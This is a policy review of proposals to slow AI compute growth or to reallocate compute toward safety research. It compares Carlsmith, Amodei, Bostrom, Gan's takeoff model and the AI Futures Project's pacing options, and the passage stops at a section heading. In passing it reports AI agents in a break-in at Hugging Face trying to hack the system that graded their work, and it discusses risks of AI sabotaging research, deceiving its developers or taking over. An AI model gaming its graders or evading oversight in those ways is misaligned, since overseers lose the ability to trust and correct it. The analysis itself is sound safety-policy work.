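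Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of restraint is to let people do alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. He imagines regulators approving each new level of development once it meets their standards. A general slowdown in compute growth is cruder, and his argument supports one only if safety researchers still get enough compute to use the extra time.

### The dangers Carlsmith concedes

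Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. Within one country, a regulator can approve or block AI models without building any, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. But rival governments would be reluctant to show their most valuable AI secrets to an international body whose staff might leak them. They might therefore end up with a single joint AI project, or with one dominant country enforcing the rules on everyone else. Either arrangement would give a small group control over very powerful technology. Governments would also need surveillance to be sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, and Carlsmith finds this much more frightening than monitoring chips.

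He also concedes that restraint could cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states, or provoke a political backlash without improving safety. Another danger is an overhang, in which developers can raise capability very quickly once a restriction fails.

These dangers depend on the policy. A national law that slows data centre construction doesn't require a joint project or much surveillance, so it would do little to concentrate power, but it wouldn't restrain foreign developers. An international agreement could restrain them, but it raises Carlsmith's worries about power. He concludes that governments should build the means to slow AI down and keep checking whether the benefits still outweigh the downsides. He disagrees with campaigners who want the AI safety community to largely abandon technical research and work on restraint instead.

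### Amodei's argument for using the extra time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown is much more useful now than it was a few years ago. He thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense because researchers would not have known how to use the time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks, he wrote, would have been like trying to understand human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

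Amodei now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment. His main example of what can go wrong is the break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet.

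This directly answers the objection that researchers learn too little from weaker models. If he is right, though, a slowdown in 2023 would have been mostly wasted, so his argument supports slowing down now but not the view that an earlier start is always better.

The argument also depends on safety research reducing the danger when it has more time. Gan cites Amodei's optimism about today's models as a reason for hope but "not a number a regulator can rely on". In Gan's scenario, reducing the danger from the final model to about 5% a month takes at least 17 months, even if the company gives all its compute to safety research. At safety's usual 5% share of compute, it takes about 47 months. Takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, and two extra years would extend that to 42, which is still slightly too short unless the company also moves compute to safety.

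Gan's results also show what happens if Amodei is wrong. One rule he tests guarantees minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which slows capability research and lengthens takeoff by a year. Across ten versions of the model in which safety research works, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability by 5.4 points. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, but part of the gain comes from giving safety a larger share of compute, which slower growth alone would not do.

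### How much time is enough

Supporters of slowing down disagree about how long it would have to last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. As a first small step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this wildly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models remain once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The waits would then total 12 weeks, and Anthropic's older models could continue the research in the meantime.

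The AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

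The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. The blogger Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause, ideally lasting decades, but he also wants a backup plan in case governments never agree to one. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan in which the leading companies would continue until the last safe moment, then use their lead over less careful competitors to work on alignment. That lead might last only two to six months, but researchers could use almost superintelligent AI during that time.

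Slower compute growth suits the long pause much better than the backup plan, because its effects take years to build up. If growth fell from 3× a year to 1.5×, companies would have 29% less compute after six months than they otherwise would. At an elasticity of 0.5, capability research would be only 16% slower. People who expect dangerous AI within a year would gain very little time from a ban on new data centres.

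### What a building ban would signal

Some supporters value a ban on data centres partly for its effect on other people's decisions. Habryka thought Sanders's proposal was important because the race to build ever more powerful AI would end if every country did the same. Others argued that a ban would show foreign governments that the United States was serious, discourage researchers from working on capabilities, and make Congress more willing to pass further restrictions. Lifland makes a similar case for an early pause, which he thinks would "signal seriousness to China".

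A ban could improve safety by leading to an international agreement, even if having less compute barely slowed capability research. But other governments would have to see the ban as a response to dangerous AI, and they might not, since safety is only one of its purposes. Amodei regards public hostility to data centres as largely an expression of wider economic anxieties. AI companies could also address complaints about electricity bills by paying for the increases, as Anthropic has pledged to do. Support for a ban might then collapse even if people were just as worried about losing control of AI.

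## The case that slower compute growth does little for safety or harms it

Sceptics object to slowing compute growth for different reasons. Some doubt that it would hold back capability research for long. Others think it would slow safety research just as much, so developers would know no more about safety when dangerous AI arrived. Still others accept that a delay could make AI safer but think too many people would die because of it.

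### Whether safety researchers need stronger models

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause in AI development would damage safety research. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they test it and fix what goes wrong. Belrose wrote that a pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which they could "already align pretty well". She didn't dispute that a pause could slow capability research where governments enforced it, but she denied that it would benefit safety.

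Belrose's evidence came from the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, which she treated as an accidental pause. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose thought the useful methods came after GPT-3, above all training language models on people's ratings of their answers. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already developed the underlying technique, learning from human feedback, by 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Others later applied it to language models.

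Events since 2023 support part of her argument, and Amodei now takes a similar view of that year's models. GPT-4 could not have broken into Hugging Face's systems, so nobody could have studied that kind of behaviour during a pause in 2023.

The same break-in counts against Belrose's optimism about alignment. She expected gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, to weaken almost any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan wouldn't help the model score well. But gradient descent strengthens whatever earns a high score, including cheating that the graders miss, and OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that graded them. One reader of Grace's essay also pointed out that researchers could have a deceptive AI to study and still not know how to train an honest one.

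Belrose's argument is much weaker against slower compute growth than against a pause. If compute grows more slowly, researchers still get stronger models, but they get them later and have longer to study each one. Her view of the danger favours slower growth, because she thought almost all of the catastrophic risk came from sudden jumps in capability. When each AI system is only modestly more powerful than the last, she wrote, researchers can use the well-tested older system to help align the new one. She feared that a pause would end in a sudden jump because of an overhang.

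In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives a more precise version of the claim that safety researchers need the actual system to work on. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have built AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general abilities, because researchers could then study the system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. His model assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then several years at roughly the pace before AGI. On these assumptions, developers should usually reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before releasing it. Slower compute growth would instead add time before AGI, when extra time helps safety least.

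Bostrom's phases are assumptions, and nobody can measure them before AGI exists. His plan also requires companies or governments to hold back a finished system that could be worth a fortune. A slowdown that begins earlier doesn't depend on anyone's restraint at that moment.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *We can prevent progress conceptual clarity and inspiration* suspected that officials would obstruct safety research more than capability research, and wrote that slowing AI is valuable only if safety progress doesn't slow too. That condition is too strict, because a safety team that works more slowly can still finish more if dangerous models are delayed enough. The suspicion about officials is reasonable where researchers would need permission to work. Belrose predicted that governments would insist on approving safety projects in case they also improved capabilities, and that this would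 slow safety research as the US Food and Drug Administration slows medical research. A limit on data centres wouldn't require anyone to approve research projects, but it would leave safety teams with fewer chips.

### What a building ban leaves alone

Other critics doubt that a construction ban would slow capability research much. One of them, who shares Sanders's fear of superintelligence, wrote in March 2026 that even a full year without construction might delay frontier AI by only months. Companies would keep using their data centres and shift money into getting more out of their existing chips, or into power supplies for the sites they planned to build after the ban.

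Simple arithmetic supports this estimate. Suppose compute would otherwise triple every year, capability research has an elasticity of 0.5, and a ban stops all additions to compute for one year, after which growth resumes at the old rate.

| When the capability level would have arrived | Delay from a one-year freeze |
|---|---|
| After 1 year | 4 months |
| After 18 months | 6 months |
| After 3 years | Nearly 10 months |

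The delay is shorter than the freeze because researchers keep working with the chips they have. It approaches a full year only for capability levels that are far away. A delay of a few months is less than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, but a longer moratorium would gain more time.

Another writer supports moratoriums but argues that they cover only half of what makes an AI system capable. Three parts need a lot of compute: the initial training on huge amounts of text, the further training that turns the model into a useful assistant, and the calculations it performs for each answer. Developers can improve the other three with far less compute: the software that lets a model act as an agent (its "harness"), the instructions and documents people give it, and the websites and data services that people are redesigning for AI agents. Most of these improvements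 are text files and ordinary code, so regulators would find them very hard to control.

Some evidence suggests that harnesses, written instructions and reliable checking affect how well AI models perform. The same model can score very differently on programming tests depending on its harness. Written instructions for a type of task raise agents' success rates by roughly 16 percentage points. An agent that succeeds half the time will succeed 75% of the time if it gets two independent attempts and a program can reliably tell which one worked.

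But two attempts also use about twice as much compute as one, and developers have to run agents many times to find the best harness. The writer concedes that scarce compute would slow this work, and that all of it together might multiply a fixed model's capability by only two or three, not ten. The writer still expects a moratorium to make an explosive rise in capability much less likely. The argument is therefore a good reason to combine compute limits with other measures rather than to reject them. Better harnesses would also help safety researchers who use AI agents.

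A ban could also move construction elsewhere, as Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, but building continued across the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The export ban in the Sanders bill is meant to prevent this, but Purser objects that it would use up American influence over the chip supply on labour and environmental rules that have little to do with AI safety.

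She also asks what Congress would do with the extra time. She would prefer a government institute with the power to test frontier models, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, goes further in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (2026), where she denies that sincere concern about safety leads to halting construction at all.

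Sanders's office says the ban is meant to give "democracy a chance to catch up", meaning time for Congress to pass the laws on the bill's list. But the ban would not in itself add any alignment research, and a Congress that agreed on AI safety could pass Purser's measures without the ban.

### Whether a moratorium would discredit AI safety

Both Purser and the critic who predicted a delay of months worried about the politics of a ban. If a left-wing senator led the campaign and most of his supporters cared about water and electricity, Republicans might come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause. They might oppose better laws later, so the campaign could harm safety even if the ban never passed.

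The partisan part of this fear looks weaker after the midterm elections. Hawley, a Republican, now wants a moratorium too, and Edwards reports an analysis that found the strongest congressional supporters of faster data centre construction were the most likely to lose their seats. The worry about motives looks better founded. According to Newsweek, Hawley cosponsored a bill in February that would make data centres supply their own power so that households don't pay for it, but this bill would do nothing about dangerous AI.

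One reader of Purser's article thought the mixture of motives could help, because people who worry about their jobs or the environment may listen more readily to warnings about AI from a movement that takes those worries seriously. No evidence yet shows whether such a coalition does more to spread concern about AI safety or to distract from it with other issues.

### Scarce compute and new kinds of AI

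Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, has suggested that compute limits could bring dangerous AI closer. He thinks large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, probably can't become AGI. If he is right, AI companies are putting enormous amounts of money and talent into a dead end. When rapid compute growth ends, perhaps between 2030 and 2032, investors may lose interest and researchers may leave the field. Limiting compute now could instead push companies to look for other approaches while they are still rich.

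A commenter on Grace's essay also guessed, though only weakly, that banning training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer by turning researchers from scaling to better algorithms. Scarcity has redirected effort before. Purser notes that export controls have pushed China to develop more efficient chips and its own supply chain. This too is an argument that capability progress would not slow, at least in the long run.

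A more worrying possibility is that the new approach might be harder to align, which would set safety back. Much of what researchers have learned about language models might not apply to it. In the most favourable version of Gan's model, freezing compute gives researchers 76% more safety knowledge by the end of takeoff. If switching to a new kind of AI made more than about 43% of their total safety knowledge useless, they would end up with less usable knowledge than if compute had grown at full speed and no switch had occurred.

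Ruthenis has serious doubts about his own argument. The success of language models has drawn so much money and talent into AI that other approaches may be getting more of both than they would have otherwise. Language models might also help researchers find their successors. And a ban might convince researchers and investors that the world doesn't want AGI of any kind, which could discourage them more than a commercial failure would. He gives little weight to the claim that language models are easier to align, because people who make it usually assume that the character a model plays is what developers need to align. On balance, he supports obstructing data centres.

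Several readers replied that other approaches would need chips too. One reader cited work by the research group MIT FutureTech on the switch from an older type of language model to the transformer, the design that current models use. The switch made training about 6 times as efficient in small experiments and 26 times as efficient in experiments with 30 times as much compute. Researchers with few chips could easily underestimate such an improvement.

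Companies with plentiful compute would also look for alternatives to language models. Another reader expected that a company with enough chips would set a thousand AI researchers to work on the basic problems, and that they would find a better approach if one existed. Scarce compute would speed up progress to AGI only if people could discover and use a route that needs far fewer chips than language models do. Such a route may exist, but if it does, AGI would be harder to prevent under any policy.

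### Whether the most careful companies would slow down most

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher then at DeepMind, wrote in a comment on Grace's essay that efforts to slow AI would probably penalise the companies that care most about safety. He imagined a public campaign for compute restrictions on companies that say they are building AGI. The rules might bind the companies with AGI safety teams but miss competitors who dismiss the idea of AGI and say they just make powerful tools. On Shah's view, although some capability research would slow down, safety would not gain, because less careful developers would then be more likely to build dangerous AI first.

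This is a strong objection to voluntary restraint and to rules that depend on what a company says about itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, doesn't slow anyone else. Bostrom warns that if governments exempted national security from a pause, AI work would move into the military, where outsiders would see less of it and the alignment work might be less competent.

A limit on data centres is harder to escape by relabelling a product. The Sanders bill identifies many data centres by their power supply and equipment, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by calling its product a tool. However, a national law doesn't reach rivals abroad.

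Even a limit that applies to everyone would slow some companies more than others. After a one-year freeze, a company that had been quadrupling its compute each year would have a quarter of what it expected, while one that had been doubling would have half. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry overall, so a freeze would set them back more than the average competitor. This is a reason to oppose a freeze for people who think these two companies are unusually careful, and a reason to support one for people who think they are the most dangerous developers.

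### What delay costs people alive today

The last objection is that even if a slowdown could make AI safer, the gain may not justify the deaths that occur during the delay. Carlsmith included these deaths in his calculation, and Bostrom builds his whole analysis around them. He compares building superintelligence, which might cure diseases and reverse ageing, to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

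His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it then increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

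This holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk is acceptable, and his later models are more cautious. In them, developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk, and people may value the near future more than the distant future and care less about each additional year of a very long life. The best delay in these models is often a few years at most, but it is longer when the risk starts out very high and safety research reduces it slowly. If safety research achieves next to nothing, waiting is usually pointless, so the best choice is to launch immediately or, at extreme levels of risk, never.

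One of his simplifications makes short delays look more harmful than they are. In his models, everyone has the same 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, about three times the actual rate that Carlsmith used. Most people who will die in the next 40 years won't die in the next two. In his basic timing model, when the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about 1.9 percentage points. With the actual death rate, a reduction of about half a point is enough, which is within the range Carlsmith calculated.

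The difference between Bostrom's death rate and the actual rate matters when the risk is low. In the most favourable version of Gan's model, where the risk starts at 75%, a freeze is easily worth its 14-month delay at either rate. If the risk started at 5%, the same freeze would lower it by about 1.4 points. To justify the delay, it would have to lower the risk by 2.6 points at Bostrom's death rate but by less than one point at the actual rate. The lives lost to delay can therefore determine whether a slowdown with a small safety gain is worthwhile, but they are irrelevant if there is no gain.

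Bostrom admits that progress against ageing without superintelligence would justify waiting much longer. He writes that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, although it could change his conclusions considerably.

Bostrom's analysis counts only the interests of people alive today, which is its most important limit. Even those interests differ, since someone old or seriously ill gains more from haste than a healthy child does. People who also care about future generations will accept much longer delays, because a delay harms those generations relatively little while extinction would prevent them from existing. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he fears that AI will kill him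 before he reaches 65. He reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, which is fair for the years before AGI but not for the period just after it, when Bostrom usually wants developers to wait.

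## The case for changing how compute is divided

A third group would let the stock of compute keep growing and regulate what companies do with it. If a company moved chips from capability research to safety teams and customers, it would reach dangerous levels of capability later, and its safety researchers would have more chips in the meantime. People would also get more use out of existing AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, objects that a ban on data centres would slow AI research but also stop people from using new AI resources to solve other problems. It wants Congress to make data centres easier to build.

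### The AI Futures Project's four options

About a week after employees of AI companies published their open letter on pacing, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to pace the leading companies. The government would start with the simplest and move to better but harder ones as auditors gained experience.

The simplest option is a temporary halt on capability gains, including in models that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. This would also stop safety research on company chips, but regulators would not have to distinguish safety research from capability research. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. The group saw a halt as a stopgap. In August, its members disagreed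 about whether aggressive pacing was worthwhile yet, and the group later came out in favour of an early pause.

Minimum shares would let research continue at a slower pace. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. They could also donate the safety compute to nonprofits. A company might try to disguise research as work for customers, for example by having another firm generate training data on its models and then buying the data. The rules would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors working inside each company would check how it used its chips, and the government would measure the capabilities of its models and adjust the shares if the models were improving too fast.

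An alternative to minimum shares is a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This weakens the feedback in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. The rule has a large effect if that feedback is strong and little effect if it is weak, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it. It would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or align its successor to its own goals. One reader worried that capabilities would build up for months without real-world feedback on alignment, and that nobody could say exactly when training ends. Gan tested a delay of this kind, long enough to hold back development by a year. Across ten versions of his model, the delay's effect on the probability of catastrophe ranged from a 12 percentage point increase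 to a 36 point decrease.

The group considers a monthly limit on risk the best option, if officials can run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would cap it at, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This limit is very high. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach about a 40% chance of catastrophe in 17 months. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose 1% because it doubts that companies could keep the risk much lower during a rapid takeoff.

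A risk limit would reward companies for anything that makes them safer, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or using a less efficient algorithm that is easier to monitor. But assessors would have to estimate a danger that nobody has measured, while companies pressed them for a low number. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder under a rule that gives every company the same shares. And a company could meet a monthly limit while neglecting alignment research that would take years to produce results.

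Gan points out that fixed shares determine how long development takes but not how dangerous it is, while a risk limit determines the danger but leaves the duration uncertain. A limit that delays development by 12 months under his main assumptions would delay it by 25 months if safety research were half as productive, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A government that can't accept a long delay might therefore prefer fixed shares, even though the danger would be more uncertain.

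### Publishing results instead of judging them

A minimum share of compute for safety research achieves little if companies use it for something else, and outsiders would struggle to tell if they did. A company knows far more about its experiments than a regulator does. Much of the research, such as training a model to follow instructions, also advances both safety and capabilities.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this judgment by requiring companies to publish the results and code from their safety compute. A company that used those chips to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and then give the improvement to all its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would mainly have to check whether it had published the work.

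Requiring publication works less well when safety researchers need company secrets. The most relevant experiments may use the newest models and the company's production code, and a company that has to publish everything may make its safety team work with older or simpler systems. The group would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for others. The auditors would make sure that any capability progress was still published, so they would have to identify it themselves, a judgment that the publication requirement was supposed to replace.

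Capabilities still advance when an improvement is published, because every company can use the new method even though none gains an advantage. The group's own projections assume that research on the 25% share would speed up capability progress as much as another 5% of compute for capability research. The rule gives companies only 5% for capability research, so this side effect is equivalent to doubling that share.

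The side effect matters much less if companies keep a large share of compute for capability research. Gan considers a case in which a chip used for safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as one used for capability research, the same ratio the group assumes. With half of all compute still in capability research and 14.5% in safety, the side effect raises the probability of catastrophe in his scenario only from 58.1% to 58.7%. The more deeply regulators cut capability research, the more accurately they need to tell it apart from safety research.

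The AI Futures Project would limit the damage from mistakes by starting with a safety share of about 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capability research. It would raise the share to 25% once the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress. It also suggests a version in which the research is not published. Auditors would check that the research was about safety and estimate how much the company would gain from using the findings in its own models. The Institute for Progress is more doubtful about policing the purpose of training. It notes that it may be impossible, even in principle, to verify compliance with a rule that allows reinforcement learning, or training by reward, only when it improves alignment.

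### Auditors and legal powers

The AI Futures Project thought the US government could require pacing immediately, with hardly any preparation. Readers of its post disagreed. One pointed out that no existing statute explicitly mentions how companies allocate compute. Officials might try the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote it to make factories produce more, not less. That reader estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years, while the project's members expect the Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could move that fast after an AI disaster, but only if someone had already worked out how the rules should work.

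Auditors would also need access that a company couldn't withdraw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but only because the company agreed to it. Another reader warned that a company could cooperate until an audit threatened to constrain its training, and then restrict access. Bank examiners avoid this problem because they have a legal right to enter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses Amodei's principles for AI legislation, which include placing evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

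Even willing companies don't yet track how much of their compute goes to safety. Gan cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic says it manages its compute as a single pool and plans for the total, not for each workload. He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September, provides for independent auditors but sets no minimum amount of compute for safety. Before enforcing a 25% share today, an auditor would have to help the company measure its current share.

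### Moving compute only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies intervention yet. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI models, write guidelines specifying in advance which risks would be unacceptable. If automated research at a company posed one of these risks, government and industry would consider moving chips and staff from that research to serving customers, making models safer, and helping society withstand cyberattacks or engineered diseases.

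A threshold could depend on what an AI system can do, such as breaking a widely used form of encryption or designing a biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with commercial equipment. It could also depend on how much harm misaligned AI had already caused. The institute offers these only as examples and sets no numbers. If a harm threshold had existed in July, the break-in at Hugging Face might or might not have crossed it.

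This conditional approach imposes little burden if automated research turns out to be harmless. It may also be easier to agree on, because people who think the dangers are imaginary should expect nobody to cross the threshold. However, the guidelines would not be binding, and the institute thinks their main value is in getting officials and companies to plan ahead.

Waiting could also waste the months in which safety research does the most good. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed covers the upper half of the capability range in under three months. If it crossed a threshold halfway up the range, officials would have to confirm the danger and move the compute within weeks, and safety researchers would have little time left to use it. A lower threshold would leave more time but also be more likely to restrict harmless research. The institute itself asks how much time policymakers would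 have to decide if capabilities were growing exponentially, but does not answer.

### Who should give up the compute

More compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. Gan compares the two in his takeoff scenario, where capability research normally gets half of the compute and customers get 45%. An imaginary regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff, about two months' worth, and no level of capability can arrive more than a year late.

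Moving compute from capability research to safety research slows capability progress, so safety researchers gain time as well as chips. If the compute comes from customers instead, models improve at the same pace and people get less use out of them. A percentage point of compute taken from capability research therefore reduces the danger 25% more than a point taken from customers.

But customers also lose when research slows. Gan assumes that the company no longer needs capability research once takeoff ends, which frees half of its chips. If customers can use all of those chips, their share jumps to 95%, and every month of delay postpones the jump. In that case, taking compute from customers during takeoff reduces danger with less loss than taking it from capability research. If customers have no use for the extra chips, they lose much less by waiting, and capability research should give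 up compute too. The two sources are equally good if customers would have 63.5% of the compute after takeoff.

Suppose customers can use all the freed chips, so they lose out when chips go to extra safety research. If safety gets the same share throughout takeoff, the regulator can raise that share from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A share that changes over time lowers it to 51%. The company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to the usual 5% by the middle of the capability range. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, varying the share in this way lowers it to 14%.

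None of this delays any model, because capability research keeps its half of the compute. By comparison, a freeze on compute growth lowered the probability to 63% at best. Moving compute to safety early can therefore do more good than a long slowdown if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

The result depends heavily on how productive safety research is assumed to be. If it were a quarter as productive, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be about 98%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% would lower it by only about one percentage point.

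The 63.5% threshold also depends on how quickly extra AI services lose their value to customers. It falls to 43% if they lose it more slowly than Gan assumes, and rises above 100% if they lose it much faster. A threshold above 100% means that capability research should give up compute no matter how much customers could use. The same is true if a company already spends more than about 64% of its compute on capability research, because a small cut then causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research, but the 73% includes free users and other internal work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

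Regulators who accept a larger loss of services have more reason to cut capability research as well. At the original limit of 11.5%, cutting research too improves the best result by less than one percentage point. If customers could lose 69% of their services during takeoff, taking compute only from them would lower the probability of catastrophe to 30%, and also taking it from capability research would lower it to 21%.

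### How growth weakens a fixed share

A limit on capability research's share of compute constrains it less over time if total compute keeps growing. In Gan's model, halving the share therefore delays the end of takeoff by only 4.1 months, compared with 7.5 months if compute didn't grow. Six months after the cut, the capability team has as many chips as it had before.

The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would make a much larger cut, taking the capability team's compute from 50% to 5% of the total. Gan's equations give a delay of about 15 months for this cut if compute grows as he assumes, and 39 months if it doesn't grow at all, though he didn't publish these figures. With the growth he assumes, the capability team would regain its original number of chips in 20 months, even after losing nine tenths of them.

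Most of the extra time also comes early. With a 5% share, about 14 of the 15 additional months fall in the lower half of the capability range, and the upper half takes 4 months instead of 2.9. The AI Futures Project would prefer the opposite, because it thinks time is most valuable late in takeoff, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment.

Gan's model gives some reason to value the early months too. Weak AI models are not very dangerous, so researchers can study them for a long time at little risk, and what they learn reduces the danger at every later stage. This holds only if lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. In Gan's comparison of pacing rules, late delays do better when safety research becomes more productive as models improve.

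Regulators could offset compute growth by reducing the share that goes to capability research. If they halved that share every six months, from 50% to 25% and then 12.5%, the capability team would always have the same number of chips. It would work as fast as if compute had stopped growing, and takeoff would last 31.7 months. Over that time, the company's total compute would grow almost 40-fold, and all of the increase would go to customers and safety research. Capping the number of chips used for capability research would have the same effect.

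### Dividing compute as a substitute for slower growth

The table compares a freeze on compute growth with the AI Futures Project's minimum shares. The results for the minimum shares are also unpublished. They come from putting those shares into Gan's equations at the start of takeoff.

| | Takeoff lasts | Time in the upper half of the capability range | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
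| Full speed | 18 months | 2.9 months | 75% |
| Compute stops growing, usual shares | 31.7 months | 7.6 months | 63% |
| Compute keeps growing, minimum shares | 33.1 months | 4.0 months | 12% |
| Minimum shares, but safety research also speeds up capability progress | 28.2 months | 3.7 months | 19% |
| Minimum shares, but the extra safety compute achieves nothing | 33.1 months | 4.0 months | 40% |

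The freeze and the minimum shares lengthen takeoff by similar amounts, but the minimum shares reduce the danger far more, partly because they give safety research five times its usual share of compute. Even without that benefit (bottom row), the minimum shares do better, because most of the extra months come while models are weak. That advantage would shrink if lessons from weak models didn't carry over to stronger ones.

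The table also relies on Gan's assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Without that assumption, the freeze looks even worse, because it leaves the safety team with no more compute than it started with, while the minimum shares leave it with about 230 times as much by the end of takeoff.

All of this assumes that companies obey the rule and that auditors can catch those that don't. Suppose a regulator held the number of chips for capability research constant, so that capability research's share of compute had fallen to 1.3% by the end of takeoff. If a company secretly used 5% of its other compute for capability research, it would have almost five times as many chips on that work as the rule allowed. Diverting the same 5% would make little difference while capability research still had half of the compute. A limit on construction is much harder to cheat,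 because a company can't relabel chips that it doesn't have. If a company broke a rule on shares, or the rule ended, the company could also move its chips back to capability research almost immediately.

Changing how compute is divided is therefore the better policy for a company that auditors can inspect closely, because it can slow capability research as much as a freeze while giving safety teams more compute. Slowing compute growth is more useful where inspectors have no access or where people disagree about what counts as safety research. Auditors have not yet enforced a minimum share of compute for safety at any leading company, and the AI Futures Project recommends testing a share of 5% to 20% before relying on the larger cuts.

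## How much capability progress depends on compute growth

In Gan's model, a freeze on compute growth lengthens takeoff by 14 months when b, the compute elasticity of capability research, is 0.5, the value he uses. The freeze would add only 4 months if b were 0.2, and 28 months if it were 0.8. Nobody has measured b directly, because that would require running the same company several times with different numbers of chips. Researchers have instead estimated it from growth trends, surveys and small experiments, and its value seems to depend on how much of the research AI does.

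### Larger training runs and more experiments

Compute raises capability by allowing larger training runs and more of the experiments that lead to better methods. The largest runs have grown by about 5× a year, and most estimates of algorithmic progress are a little lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that range from just under 3× to about 4× a year. If training runs grow 5× a year and methods improve 3.5×, larger runs account for 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, close to the half that Habryka's guess requires. This split is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, methods might improve tenfold a year or more, and relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. If methods did improve tenfold a year, larger runs would account for only 41%.

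Even an exact split of progress between compute and algorithms wouldn't show what happens when compute stops growing. Some people argue, reasonably, that a ban on larger training runs would at most double the time to advanced AI, because researchers find better algorithms through many small runs. But if total compute grows more slowly, researchers can also run fewer small experiments than they otherwise would, so they find some better methods later or never.

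### A model in which progress follows compute growth

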